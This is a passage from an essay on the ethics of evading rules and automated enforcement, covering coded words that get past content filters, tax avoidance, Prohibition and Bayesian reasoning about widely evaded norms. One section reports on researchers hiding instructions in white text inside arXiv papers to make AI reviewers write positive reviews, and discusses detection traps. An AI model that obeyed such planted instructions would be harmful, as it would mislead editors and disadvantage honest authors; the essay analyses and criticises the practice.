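On the traditional view, people who break a law secretly and hope to escape punishment are avoiding accountability, so they look like ordinary offenders whatever their motive. Several philosophers reply that people can act covertly and take responsibility afterwards. They count Edward Snowden as a civil disobedient because he secretly copied documents about American mass surveillance but later publicly explained why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others point out that nobody can reasonably expect protesters to submit to very long sentences. Narendra easily meets the standard of taking responsibility afterwards, since she explained her spelling to a national newspaper under her own name.

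Evasion may also be unfair to people who comply. If ten neighbours agree to save water in a drought and one waters his lawn at night, he still benefits from the water the others save. This objection is serious when following a norm produces a benefit that everyone shares, as paying tax does. It has little force against evading a ban on criticising the government, because people who keep quiet aren't producing anything that the critics enjoy.

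Even justified evaders can make life harder for others if the operator responds by broadening the filter. The operator is mostly to blame for that, but an evader with several methods should prefer one that is less likely to get other people into trouble.

Evasion may also keep a bad norm alive. Once Narendra's videos reach her audience, she has less reason to appeal, and Meta has one fewer complaint to answer. Scott replied that small acts add up, like the tiny animals that build a coral reef on which a ship eventually runs aground. Delmas similarly argues that when many people quietly refuse to serve in a war, for example, they can have nearly the same effect as a public protest.

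Both replies work best against an authority that needs something from the people it governs. A state has to notice when it receives only half the rice or half the soldiers it is owed. But a platform that wants certain words off the screen gets what it wants when everyone respells them, and it can record the result as a success. Evasion therefore puts less pressure on a filter's operator than it put on the Malaysian tithe collectors.

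But evasion can be worthwhile without changing the norm. People who chain themselves to trees may only delay the loggers, but that still protects the forest for a while. If the nurse respells "fentanyl" to get her warning past the filter, she may save someone's life, even if the filter is just as bad a year later.

Critics also say that uncivil tactics alienate the public. Delmas answers in HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) that the evidence comes from research on violence, and that nothing supports extending it to covert or evasive acts. Her reply seems right, but it leaves open whether covert acts win anyone over.

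Another difficulty is that almost everyone can think of a reason why the norm that binds them is unjust.

The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, counts it as "technological civil disobedience" when businesses ignore rules they find confusing or expensive. Coke (2018) raises a related worry that Raz's theory may justify people in obeying selectively, depending on the reasons that apply to them.

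Rawls limited the problem by requiring protesters to appeal to widely accepted principles of justice. His critics say that this excludes causes that few people yet accept, such as the ethical treatment of animals. Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and large ones also helps. If someone adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, anybody can see the mistake without redoing the sum, even if the answer is nearly right, whereas an answer that is wrong by thousands may look plausible.

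Raz didn't say whether a clear mistake cancels a directive's authority, but evaders can use the distinction to check themselves. A filter that treats a warning about fentanyl as an advert for it has made a clear mistake. A taxpayer who thinks the top rate should be 30 percent instead of 45 would have to redo all the reasoning behind the rate to show that it was mistaken. Outsiders can also check much of the second and third premises by asking whether there was a working appeal process and whom the evasion harmed.

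### The value of imperfect enforcement

Some scholars defend the opportunity to disobey without defending everyone who takes it. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming officials would be lenient and couldn't catch everyone, and that automation removes both limits. Hartzog and colleagues want any authority that automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, analysis or punishment) to keep some inefficiency or human judgment at another. For instance, if cameras detect the offence, a person should review the case or hear the appeal.

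Part of Hartzog and colleagues' reasoning is that automated enforcers make mistakes. For example, a speed camera doesn't record that a driver is rushing a patient to hospital. Better technology could reduce such mistakes, but they also think that society needs "breathing space" in which people can break laws. That argument would apply even to a machine that never made an error. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) likewise warns that some automated searches endanger society because they detect crime too well.

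Custers compares the law to a species that needs genetic variation to survive when its surroundings change. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and some later repealed them. Custers, citing the German legal scholar Timo Rademacher among others, warns that enforcement can become too effective for people to see it as fair. An essay that Schneier quotes in *The Value of Breaking the Law* gives the example of Minnesota, where sodomy laws effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001 and same-sex marriage became legal in 2013. If the police had caught every same-sex couple while the sodomy laws were in force, far fewer voters would have known one.

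Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect to have this effect. Software that detects only one breach in a hundred will probably miss a couple who break such a law a few times. But if they break it every day, and each day's chance of detection is independent, the software has a 97 percent chance of catching them within a year.

The argument for imperfect enforcement has limits. Few people would want to leave room for murder, and leniency towards crimes that have victims harms those victims. Officials also apply leniency unevenly. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that police discretion lets officers act on racial stereotypes, and that automation could remove some of this. Custers also denies that anyone has a right to break the law. The argument is therefore strongest when people seriously dispute whether a norm is just and breaking it harms nobody else. It gives lawmakers a reason not to fully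 automate the enforcement of such norms, but someone who evades one still needs the three premises to justify doing so.

### Censored criticism and health education

The Chinese academics who share allegorical poems instead of openly discussing government policy satisfy all three premises. A government has little claim to decide its citizens' political opinions, and a ban on criticism prevents people from objecting to the ban itself. The poems harm nobody, although a colleague who receives one could get into trouble, so the sender should choose recipients carefully. This defence covers criticism, but not everything else a censor forbids. A coded message organising an attack on a minority would fail the third premise, no matter how illegitimate the censor was.

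Narendra has a good case for a different reason. If Meta's rule allows medical teaching, she is evading only a misreading of it. The second premise looks doubtful, because she could have appealed, but the point of requiring people to try official channels first is to protect norms that have authority. It would be odd to make her spend hours on appeals before she may do what the rule already permits. Her spelling has a small drawback, since it may confuse deaf viewers who rely on the subtitles or people still learning English.

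If the rule does cover educational videos, she would have more reason to appeal or complain publicly before changing her spelling, since she chose to use the service. The harm would still be slight, so the evasion would probably be permissible if the appeal or complaint failed.

Someone who promotes a fake cancer cure may believe just as sincerely that he is educating people about health. His sincerity doesn't protect a patient who gives up chemotherapy, and under the third premise his evasion isn't legitimate even if the platform's filter is unreliable and its appeals process is useless.

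### Wealthy taxpayers

All three premises usually fail for wealthy people who avoid tax in a democracy. Tax can fund shared services only if people pay even when they disagree with the rate, so disagreeing doesn't release a taxpayer from paying. A wealthy taxpayer can also object openly more easily than almost anyone, by going to court, lobbying ministers or refusing to pay as Thoreau did. Other people bear the cost of avoidance, because the government has to collect the missing money from someone else, borrow it or spend less.

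Sir William Vestey may have had a fair complaint that his competitors in Chicago paid almost no British tax. But he was able to put it to a royal commission, and it justified taxing the Chicago companies at least as much as it justified exempting his own. When his family's business moved its headquarters to Argentina, British firms that couldn't move still had to pay the wartime rates.

A common defense of tax avoidance is that it needs no excuse because it is legal, which may be sound but makes avoidance an ordinary use of the law rather than resistance to it. The American judge Learned Hand, for example, wrote in 1934 that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible. A taxpayer whom a program wrongly charges twice on the same income has a much better grievance, though they can normally appeal.

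### Instructions hidden in papers

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on the preprint site arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. The researchers had hidden the instructions in white text or tiny letters. Ten papers told the model to write a positive review, three told it to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the whole review, including strengths to praise and minor weaknesses that would be easy to fix.

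A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the hidden prompts as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI, according to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review*. Another author defended them more fully in an interview in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025). This author had a paper rejected after what looked like a purely AI-written review, although the other two reviewers leaned towards accepting it. The reviewer didn't answer follow-up questions, and the editors didn't appoint a replacement.

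Such an author can reasonably claim that the first two premises hold. If a conference bans AI reviews, a reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's verdict has no authority to impose it. The editors had also already failed to help. The claim is weaker where there is no ban. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46 percent prohibited AI in peer review, 32 percent allowed limited use and 22 percent gave no guidance, according to a study Lin cites.

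The third premise is false, because the instructions could win a place that another author deserved. Lin cites research in which manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. If one of three reviews rose by that much, the paper's average would rise by almost 0.9 points, enough to decide a borderline case. In Lin's own test, however, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

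The interviewed author compared the instruction to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens if nobody breaks the rules. But hot sauce hurts the thief and shows who he is. A reviewer whose chatbot produces unearned praise suffers nothing, and neither the author nor the editors find out. The author benefits if nobody detects the violation. The machine-learning conference ICML compared the instruction to a bribe, which fits better. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

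An honest trap would reveal the use of AI without helping the author. Lin suggests an instruction to review a different paper, or to replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The interviewed author said a neutral instruction would have been better in hindsight, but worried that reviewers would notice an obvious one and work around it. A hidden marker such as the Cyrillic letter largely avoids that problem. ICML accepts instructions meant only to detect AI, and its organisers later planted their own. An author who used such an instruction where AI reviews were banned, and reported the result to the editors, would have a good case that all three premises hold.

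Lin calls the self-serving instructions a questionable research practice, a term that leaves open why people wrote them. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that people copied them from one another. Some may have thought they were resisting bad reviewers, but they asked for favorable reviews.

### Objecting to the machine itself

The ecologist Timothée Poisot had a different complaint about AI reviews. One of the reports on his manuscript contained a sentence in which a chatbot offered a revised version of the review. Poisot, who could have asked ChatGPT for comments himself, wrote that he submits papers to get comments from his peers, and that without them the social contract of peer review is gone.

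We can separate this complaint from an objection to a norm by imagining software that applies the norm without error. Narendra's complaint would disappear, because the software would classify her videos as medical teaching. The Chinese academics would be worse off, because the software would interpret their poems correctly. Poisot's objection would remain, because he still would not have heard from his peers.

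The objection is to being judged by a machine, so it still applies when the rules allow machine reviews. Starting with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives every paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. The AI review contains no score, and people make the final decision. Authors who submit to the conference can't say that a lazy reviewer has broken the rules, but they can still object to a machine commenting on their work. Their objection is weaker than Poisot's because they also get human reviews.

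Not everyone prefers a human judge. A driver whom police keep stopping because of her race may prefer a traffic camera. The objection to machines is most convincing where people have been promised a person's judgment, as in peer review, or where they need someone who can listen to an explanation.

People who object to being judged by a machine can ask for a human judge, withdraw their work, or try to stop the machine from judging it. An author who objects might hide the instruction "refuse to review this paper" in the text. A hidden request for praise doesn't fit this objection, because it helps the author only if a machine reviews the paper and somebody relies on the review.

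## What evasion reveals about a norm

When thousands of people evade the same norm, there are at least four possible explanations. The norm may be at fault, but people also evade norms for reasons that have little to do with justice.

When people evade a norm, the norm may be unjust, like the ban on criticism that leads Chinese academics to send one another poems. The enforcer may be misreading a sound norm, as in Tanaya Narendra's case if Meta's rule allows medical teaching. A sound norm may also be expensive to obey, as national insurance was for the firms that paid bonuses in wine. Or people may be mistaken about the norm, like the protesters in Los Angeles who wrote "music festival" to get round a ban that TikTok apparently didn't have.

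An operator who picks the wrong explanation for evasion can make things worse. If Meta took Narendra for someone selling explicit material, it might train its filter to catch "seggs", and more educators would have to use coded language.

### How much evasion should change an opinion

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a norm is unjustified, then learns that people widely evade it. How much this should change the official's mind depends on how often people evade justified norms too. Say that people widely evade 80 percent of unjustified norms and 40 percent of justified ones. (These figures, like the others in this calculation, are only illustrative.)

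Out of 1,000 such norms, 300 are unjustified, and people widely evade 240 of those. They also widely evade 280 of the 700 justified norms. So 240 of the 520 widely evaded norms, or about 46 percent, are unjustified. The official should be more suspicious of the norm than before, but it is still more likely to be justified than not.

Suppose the official finds that people with nothing to gain are also evading the norm, like the Americans who hid Central American asylum-seekers. Say this happens with 60 percent of unjustified norms and 10 percent of justified ones. That leaves 144 unjustified norms and 28 justified ones, so the chance that the norm is unjustified rises to about 84 percent. If the official instead finds that only people who profit are evading the norm, the chance falls to about 28 percent, slightly below where it began.

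Bayes' theorem gives the same results more compactly:

*odds after a sign* = *odds before it* × P(sign | unjustified) / P(sign | justified)

The odds start at 3 to 7. Widespread evasion doubles them, and evasion by people with nothing to gain multiplies the result by six, giving odds of 36 to 7, or a probability of 84 percent.

This assumes that the two signs are independent once we know whether the norm is justified. They often aren't, because people copy one another. When a coded word becomes fashionable, people with nothing to gain will use it whether or not the norm is justified. Suppose that among widely evaded norms, such people join in evading 60 percent of the unjustified ones and 40 percent of the justified ones. Finding them then raises the chance that the norm is unjustified only from 46 to 56 percent.

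Evasion is also weaker evidence when it is easy. Someone who hides a family from the immigration authorities risks prosecution, so they probably have a strong reason, but respelling a word takes almost no effort. If people widely evaded 80 percent of both kinds of norm, the official would learn nothing from evasion and should stay at 30 percent.

### Telling the explanations apart

Four observations help to separate the explanations.

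| | Unjust norm | Misread norm | Costly norm | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evades? | People it restricts, and others who help them | People whose lawful conduct resembles a violation | People who gain most from breaking it | Anyone who has heard the rumour |
| Does the conduct harm third parties? | Usually not | Usually not | Often | Usually not |
| Do evaders defend it in public? | Yes, if that is safe | Yes, by citing the norm | Rarely, except as legal | Yes |
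| Does evasion stop when the operator corrects the reading? | No | Mostly | No | Only if people learn the truth |

The creators whom Klug and colleagues interviewed fit the second column well. One queer creator used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense, and TikTok kept removing the posts as hate speech, so the creator began writing "f" followed by a baguette emoji instead. A sex educator used a peach emoji to avoid violations for nudity. Both were discussing subjects that a crude filter could easily misclassify as forbidden.

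Whether evaders defend their conduct publicly is useful evidence only where people can speak safely, since a dissident may have to keep quiet about a good reason. It also matters whether they defend the result or only their reading of the rule. A firm that pays bonuses in wine may say openly that wine isn't on the list of taxable assets, but it is less likely to argue that well-paid bankers deserve an exemption that nurses don't get.

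An operator can investigate the last row by restoring the plain wording of coded posts and running them through the filter. If the filter passes them, the users were wrong to expect removal. If it removes posts that the norm allows, it is misreading the norm. The operator can then correct the filter, tell a random half of the affected users about the correction, and see whether they return to ordinary spelling sooner than the rest.

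Some may not believe the announcement, just as Chinese creators keep altering words despite Douyin's denials. Zhao argues that the practice even reinforces restrictive norms, presumably because each altered caption suggests to viewers that the plain word is dangerous. Viewers who believe this can then start altering the word too, even if the belief is false, and their captions make it seem true to others.

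People can also use the same code for different reasons. If a platform examined 200 posts with a disguised word for fentanyl, it might find 120 from dealers, 50 from people giving warnings and 30 from film reviewers who wrongly thought the word was banned. The platform would be wrong to treat all 200 as protests against the drug policy, or to treat them all as adverts.

Another approach is to ask people why they broke a rule. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 10,487 users who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse, or suicide and self-harm. About 33 percent said they had thought the post was appropriate, 18.5 percent that they were defending themselves or someone else, and 13 percent that they had seen others post similar things. Only 1.6 percent said they had wanted to harm someone. Even after Twitter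 had notified them of a violation, a quarter either thought it had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure whether it did.

These people broke the rules openly, so their reasons may differ from those of people who evade enforcement. Only 5.6 percent of those who saw the invitation started the survey, and few people admit to malice. Katsaros and colleagues take the answers as a sign that many users don't know the rules, but "I thought it was appropriate" could also come from someone who knows a rule and rejects it.

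### Fair treatment

Some people evade a norm they accept because they resent how its enforcer treats them. The American psychologist Tom Tyler made an influential case for the importance of fair treatment in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. According to *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), Tyler found that people obey the law mainly because they think it is right to, not out of self-interest. They were more likely to comply if they considered the authorities legitimate, and that judgment depended heavily on whether the police and courts followed fair procedures, such as letting people give their side of the story.

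If Tyler is right, evasion may be better evidence about the enforcer than about the norm. A filter that removes posts without explanation could lead people to evade it even if they agree with the policy. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that threats can weaken people's own commitment to a rule. Compliance is also harder to interpret, because fair procedures might persuade people to obey an unjust norm. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* argues, for a similar reason, that tactics that help the police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work.

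Hamilton thought Tyler was right to emphasise fairness but suspected the theory had limits. Revolutionary leaders tend to talk about unfair outcomes rather than unfair procedures, and people who don't have enough potatoes may not be satisfied with being free to complain about the shortage.

The evidence that fair treatment causes compliance is also weaker than the evidence that the two go together. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, think fair treatment is valuable in itself but expect it to have only modest effects on obedience. Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, report that Nagin and Telep had pointed out in an earlier article that the causation could run the other way. People who already obey the law may think better of the police.

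An experiment can show the direction of causation. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 120 high-crime streets in three American cities between two groups of officers. One group had five days of training in fair treatment, while the other had half a day on patrol tactics and data collection. Crime fell by 14 percent on the first group's streets relative to the second's, although the first group made many fewer arrests. Residents of the first group's streets were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they didn't rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. The training may therefore have reduced crime in some way other than the one Tyler proposed. The survey could also have missed a change in opinion, because the pandemic left only 109 final interviews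 in Houston.

Twitter users who felt the platform had treated them fairly were slightly less likely to break its rules again within 90 days, but the full statistical model, which included past violations, explained only 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. Katsaros and colleagues note that their survey can't show causation, but they cite an earlier study by Tyler's group in which people who were taught about the rules after a removal had fewer posts removed later. An operator who sees a lot of evasion therefore has some reason to improve its explanations before concluding that the norm is wrong, though better explanations may not change behaviour much.

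### Exit, voice and evasion

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Managers who lose customers know that something is wrong but not necessarily what, which they can learn from complaints. People who feel loyal are more likely to stay and complain.

Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even as they lost business to lorries. The railways could rely on public money, so losing customers didn't force them to improve. The customers who left also included those who would have complained most loudly if they'd had no alternative.

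People who evade a rule don't leave or complain. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 health educators, of whom 100 leave the platform, 100 appeal and 800 respell their words to get past it. A manager who tracks departures and appeals would count only 200 dissatisfied people. If respelling were impossible, some of the 800 would also have left or appealed, so easier evasion makes the problem look smaller.

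The platform could get a truer picture by counting the altered words and asking the authors why they chose them.

### Alcohol prohibition

People often cite alcohol prohibition in the United States as proof that a widely evaded norm is a bad one. The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1919 and repealed in 1933, banned making, selling and transporting "intoxicating" drinks. Smugglers and illegal distillers supplied people who still wanted to drink. Grape growers sold a concentrate that the law didn't forbid, and customers could add water and let it ferment.

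Nobody kept records of illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so economists have to estimate how much people drank. Using statistics on deaths, mental health and crime, Miron and Zwiebel found in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70 percent within several years. Dills (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, attributes a 10–20 percent fall in cirrhosis to the national ban. But *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* concludes that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. If Miron and Zwiebel are right, the ban reduced drinking considerably, but people became better at evading it.

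People at the time disagreed about what evasion of Prohibition meant. *The Prohibition Issue*, a 1921 editorial, reports both the claim that Americans were ignoring a law they "had no voice in passing" and the reply that candidates who supported the ban kept winning elections.

The historian Jack Blocker gives one reason why both could be true in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006). Some voters were "drinking drys", who drank but wanted to stop other people from drinking. Blocker suggests that if there were enough of them, weak enforcement could even have increased support for the ban, because they could still get alcohol themselves. In that case, evasion was poor evidence of opposition. In 1928, voters chose Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban, over an opponent of it. Blocker thinks they turned against it mainly because of the Great Depression, when repeal promised jobs and tax revenue.

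Hoover's victory is weak evidence too, since people vote for a president for many reasons. But voters also supported prohibition in state referendums after the amendment passed.

Some evaders may have objected only to how Congress interpreted the amendment. It didn't define "intoxicating", and brewers expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal. The Volstead Act, which put the ban into effect, set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol. Someone who drank illegal beer could therefore have supported the amendment as they had understood it. This resembles a misreading by an enforcer, except that Congress had the power to choose the definition.

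Drinking can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. *Legalise it* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) estimates that repeal led to 4,493 additional infant deaths a year, perhaps because some mothers drank more during pregnancy. The estimated increase occurred both in counties that allowed alcohol sales and in neighbouring ones that didn't. If the estimate is right, the ban served a serious purpose, though it may still have restricted people too much.

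The evasion is consistent with a norm that was hard to obey and stricter than many of its supporters had expected. It doesn't show that most Americans in the 1920s thought the ban unjust, or that they would have been wrong to think so.

### Counting evasion as a vote

Campaigners for repeal used evasion as an argument. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, backed mainly by conservative businessmen, and a more popular women's organisation both emphasised the lawlessness they blamed on the ban. Blocker thinks this persuaded few voters in the 1920s. But if the government had promised to repeal any law that enough people broke, the campaigners would have had good reason to organise more lawbreaking.

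A platform would create the same incentive if it relaxed a rule whenever enough people evaded it. Suppose it reconsiders a ban once users publish 10,000 coded posts a day about the banned subject. Two hundred dealers could reach that number with 50 posts each, and a chatbot could write them. By Goodhart's law, the number of coded posts would no longer be a sign of honest disagreement.

Organised groups could make the official's two signs of an unjustified norm much less informative. Suppose they raise the share of justified norms that people widely evade from 40 to 70 percent. Suppose they also recruit supporters who seem to have nothing to gain, so that such people appear in 50 percent of those cases instead of 10 percent. An official who sees both signs should then put the chance that the norm is unjustified at about 37 percent, down from 84 percent.

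An operator can reduce the danger by using evasion to decide which norms to examine, without promising to change them. It can then look at evidence that is harder for organisers to fake, such as whether the conduct hurts anyone. Even correcting the filter is not a perfect test, because organisers who want the whole rule abolished could keep writing in code after the filter stops removing lawful posts.

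### Silence under strict enforcement

If an authority prevents all evasion, it can no longer tell whether people accept a norm or are afraid to break it. The economist Timur Kuran calls one form of this problem preference falsification. People falsify their preferences when they choose to express something in public that differs from what they would express without social pressure (Kuran, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*).

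Kuran told Persuasion that people don't like doing this, and he uses the idea to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Suppose ten people all dislike their government. The first will criticise it whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak only if two others already have, the fourth needs three others, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first speaks, so the government seems to have one critic. If the second person comes to need only one other, they speak too. That is enough for the third, then the fourth, and soon all ten are criticising the government, although only the second person has changed.

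A coded message is a milder way to express an opinion than stating it openly. An academic who shares an allegorical poem lets colleagues know that they aren't alone, and an official who understands the poem learns that some people are unhappy. If the authorities punish such poems too, they may mistake the silence that follows for agreement.

The official's figures show why that would be a mistake. Under the original assumptions, people don't widely evade 60 of the 300 unjustified norms or 420 of the 700 justified ones. If the official sees no widespread evasion of a norm, the chance that it is unjustified therefore drops from 30 to 12.5 percent. But if enforcement is so strict that people widely evade only 5 percent of each kind of norm, the absence of widespread evasion isn't evidence either way, and the chance stays at 30 percent.

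Strict enforcement can also deprive an automated censor of the examples it needs to learn from. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a government represses people, the less information their posts contain for training AI. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). AI became less accurate at censorship where there was already more censorship and repression, according to the study's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

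The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that new homophones, puns and cultural references make censorship even harder. Newer models may have less of this problem if their training data also includes uncensored text published abroad, but that text may contain few of the codes that people inside the country invent.

A government that wanted better information could tolerate mild evasion and study the posts. But the posts would also help it identify its critics, so people would write them only if they believed the government wouldn't use them that way.
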